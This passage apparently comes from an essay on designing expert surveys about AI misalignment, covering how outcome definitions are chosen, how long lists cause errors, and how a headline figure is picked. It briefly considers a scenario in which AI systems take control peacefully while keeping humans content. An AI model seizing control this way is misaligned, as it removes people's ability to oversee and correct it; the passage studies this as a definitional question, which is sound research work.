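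Several definitions can still omit the same consideration. If AI systems took control peacefully and kept a large human population very content, the result would belong in the last row, the best outcome in the survey, but Greenblatt would call it an existential catastrophe. The institute asked separately when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but some participants didn't think this was necessarily bad. A survey about misalignment should therefore ask both who is in control and how people are faring, and let respondents combine the answers.

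Longer lists also leave less time for each item and make mistakes more likely. The institute had to discard one sceptic's answers to four of its outcomes after correcting an error in the wording, and several people skipped the "other" category. For most surveys, three or four definitions would be a reasonable compromise: one that observers can check, one close to what people mean by misalignment, and one or two that cover the futures the first two leave out. The organiser should decide in advance which one will supply the headline figure, or readers will choose the one that suits them.
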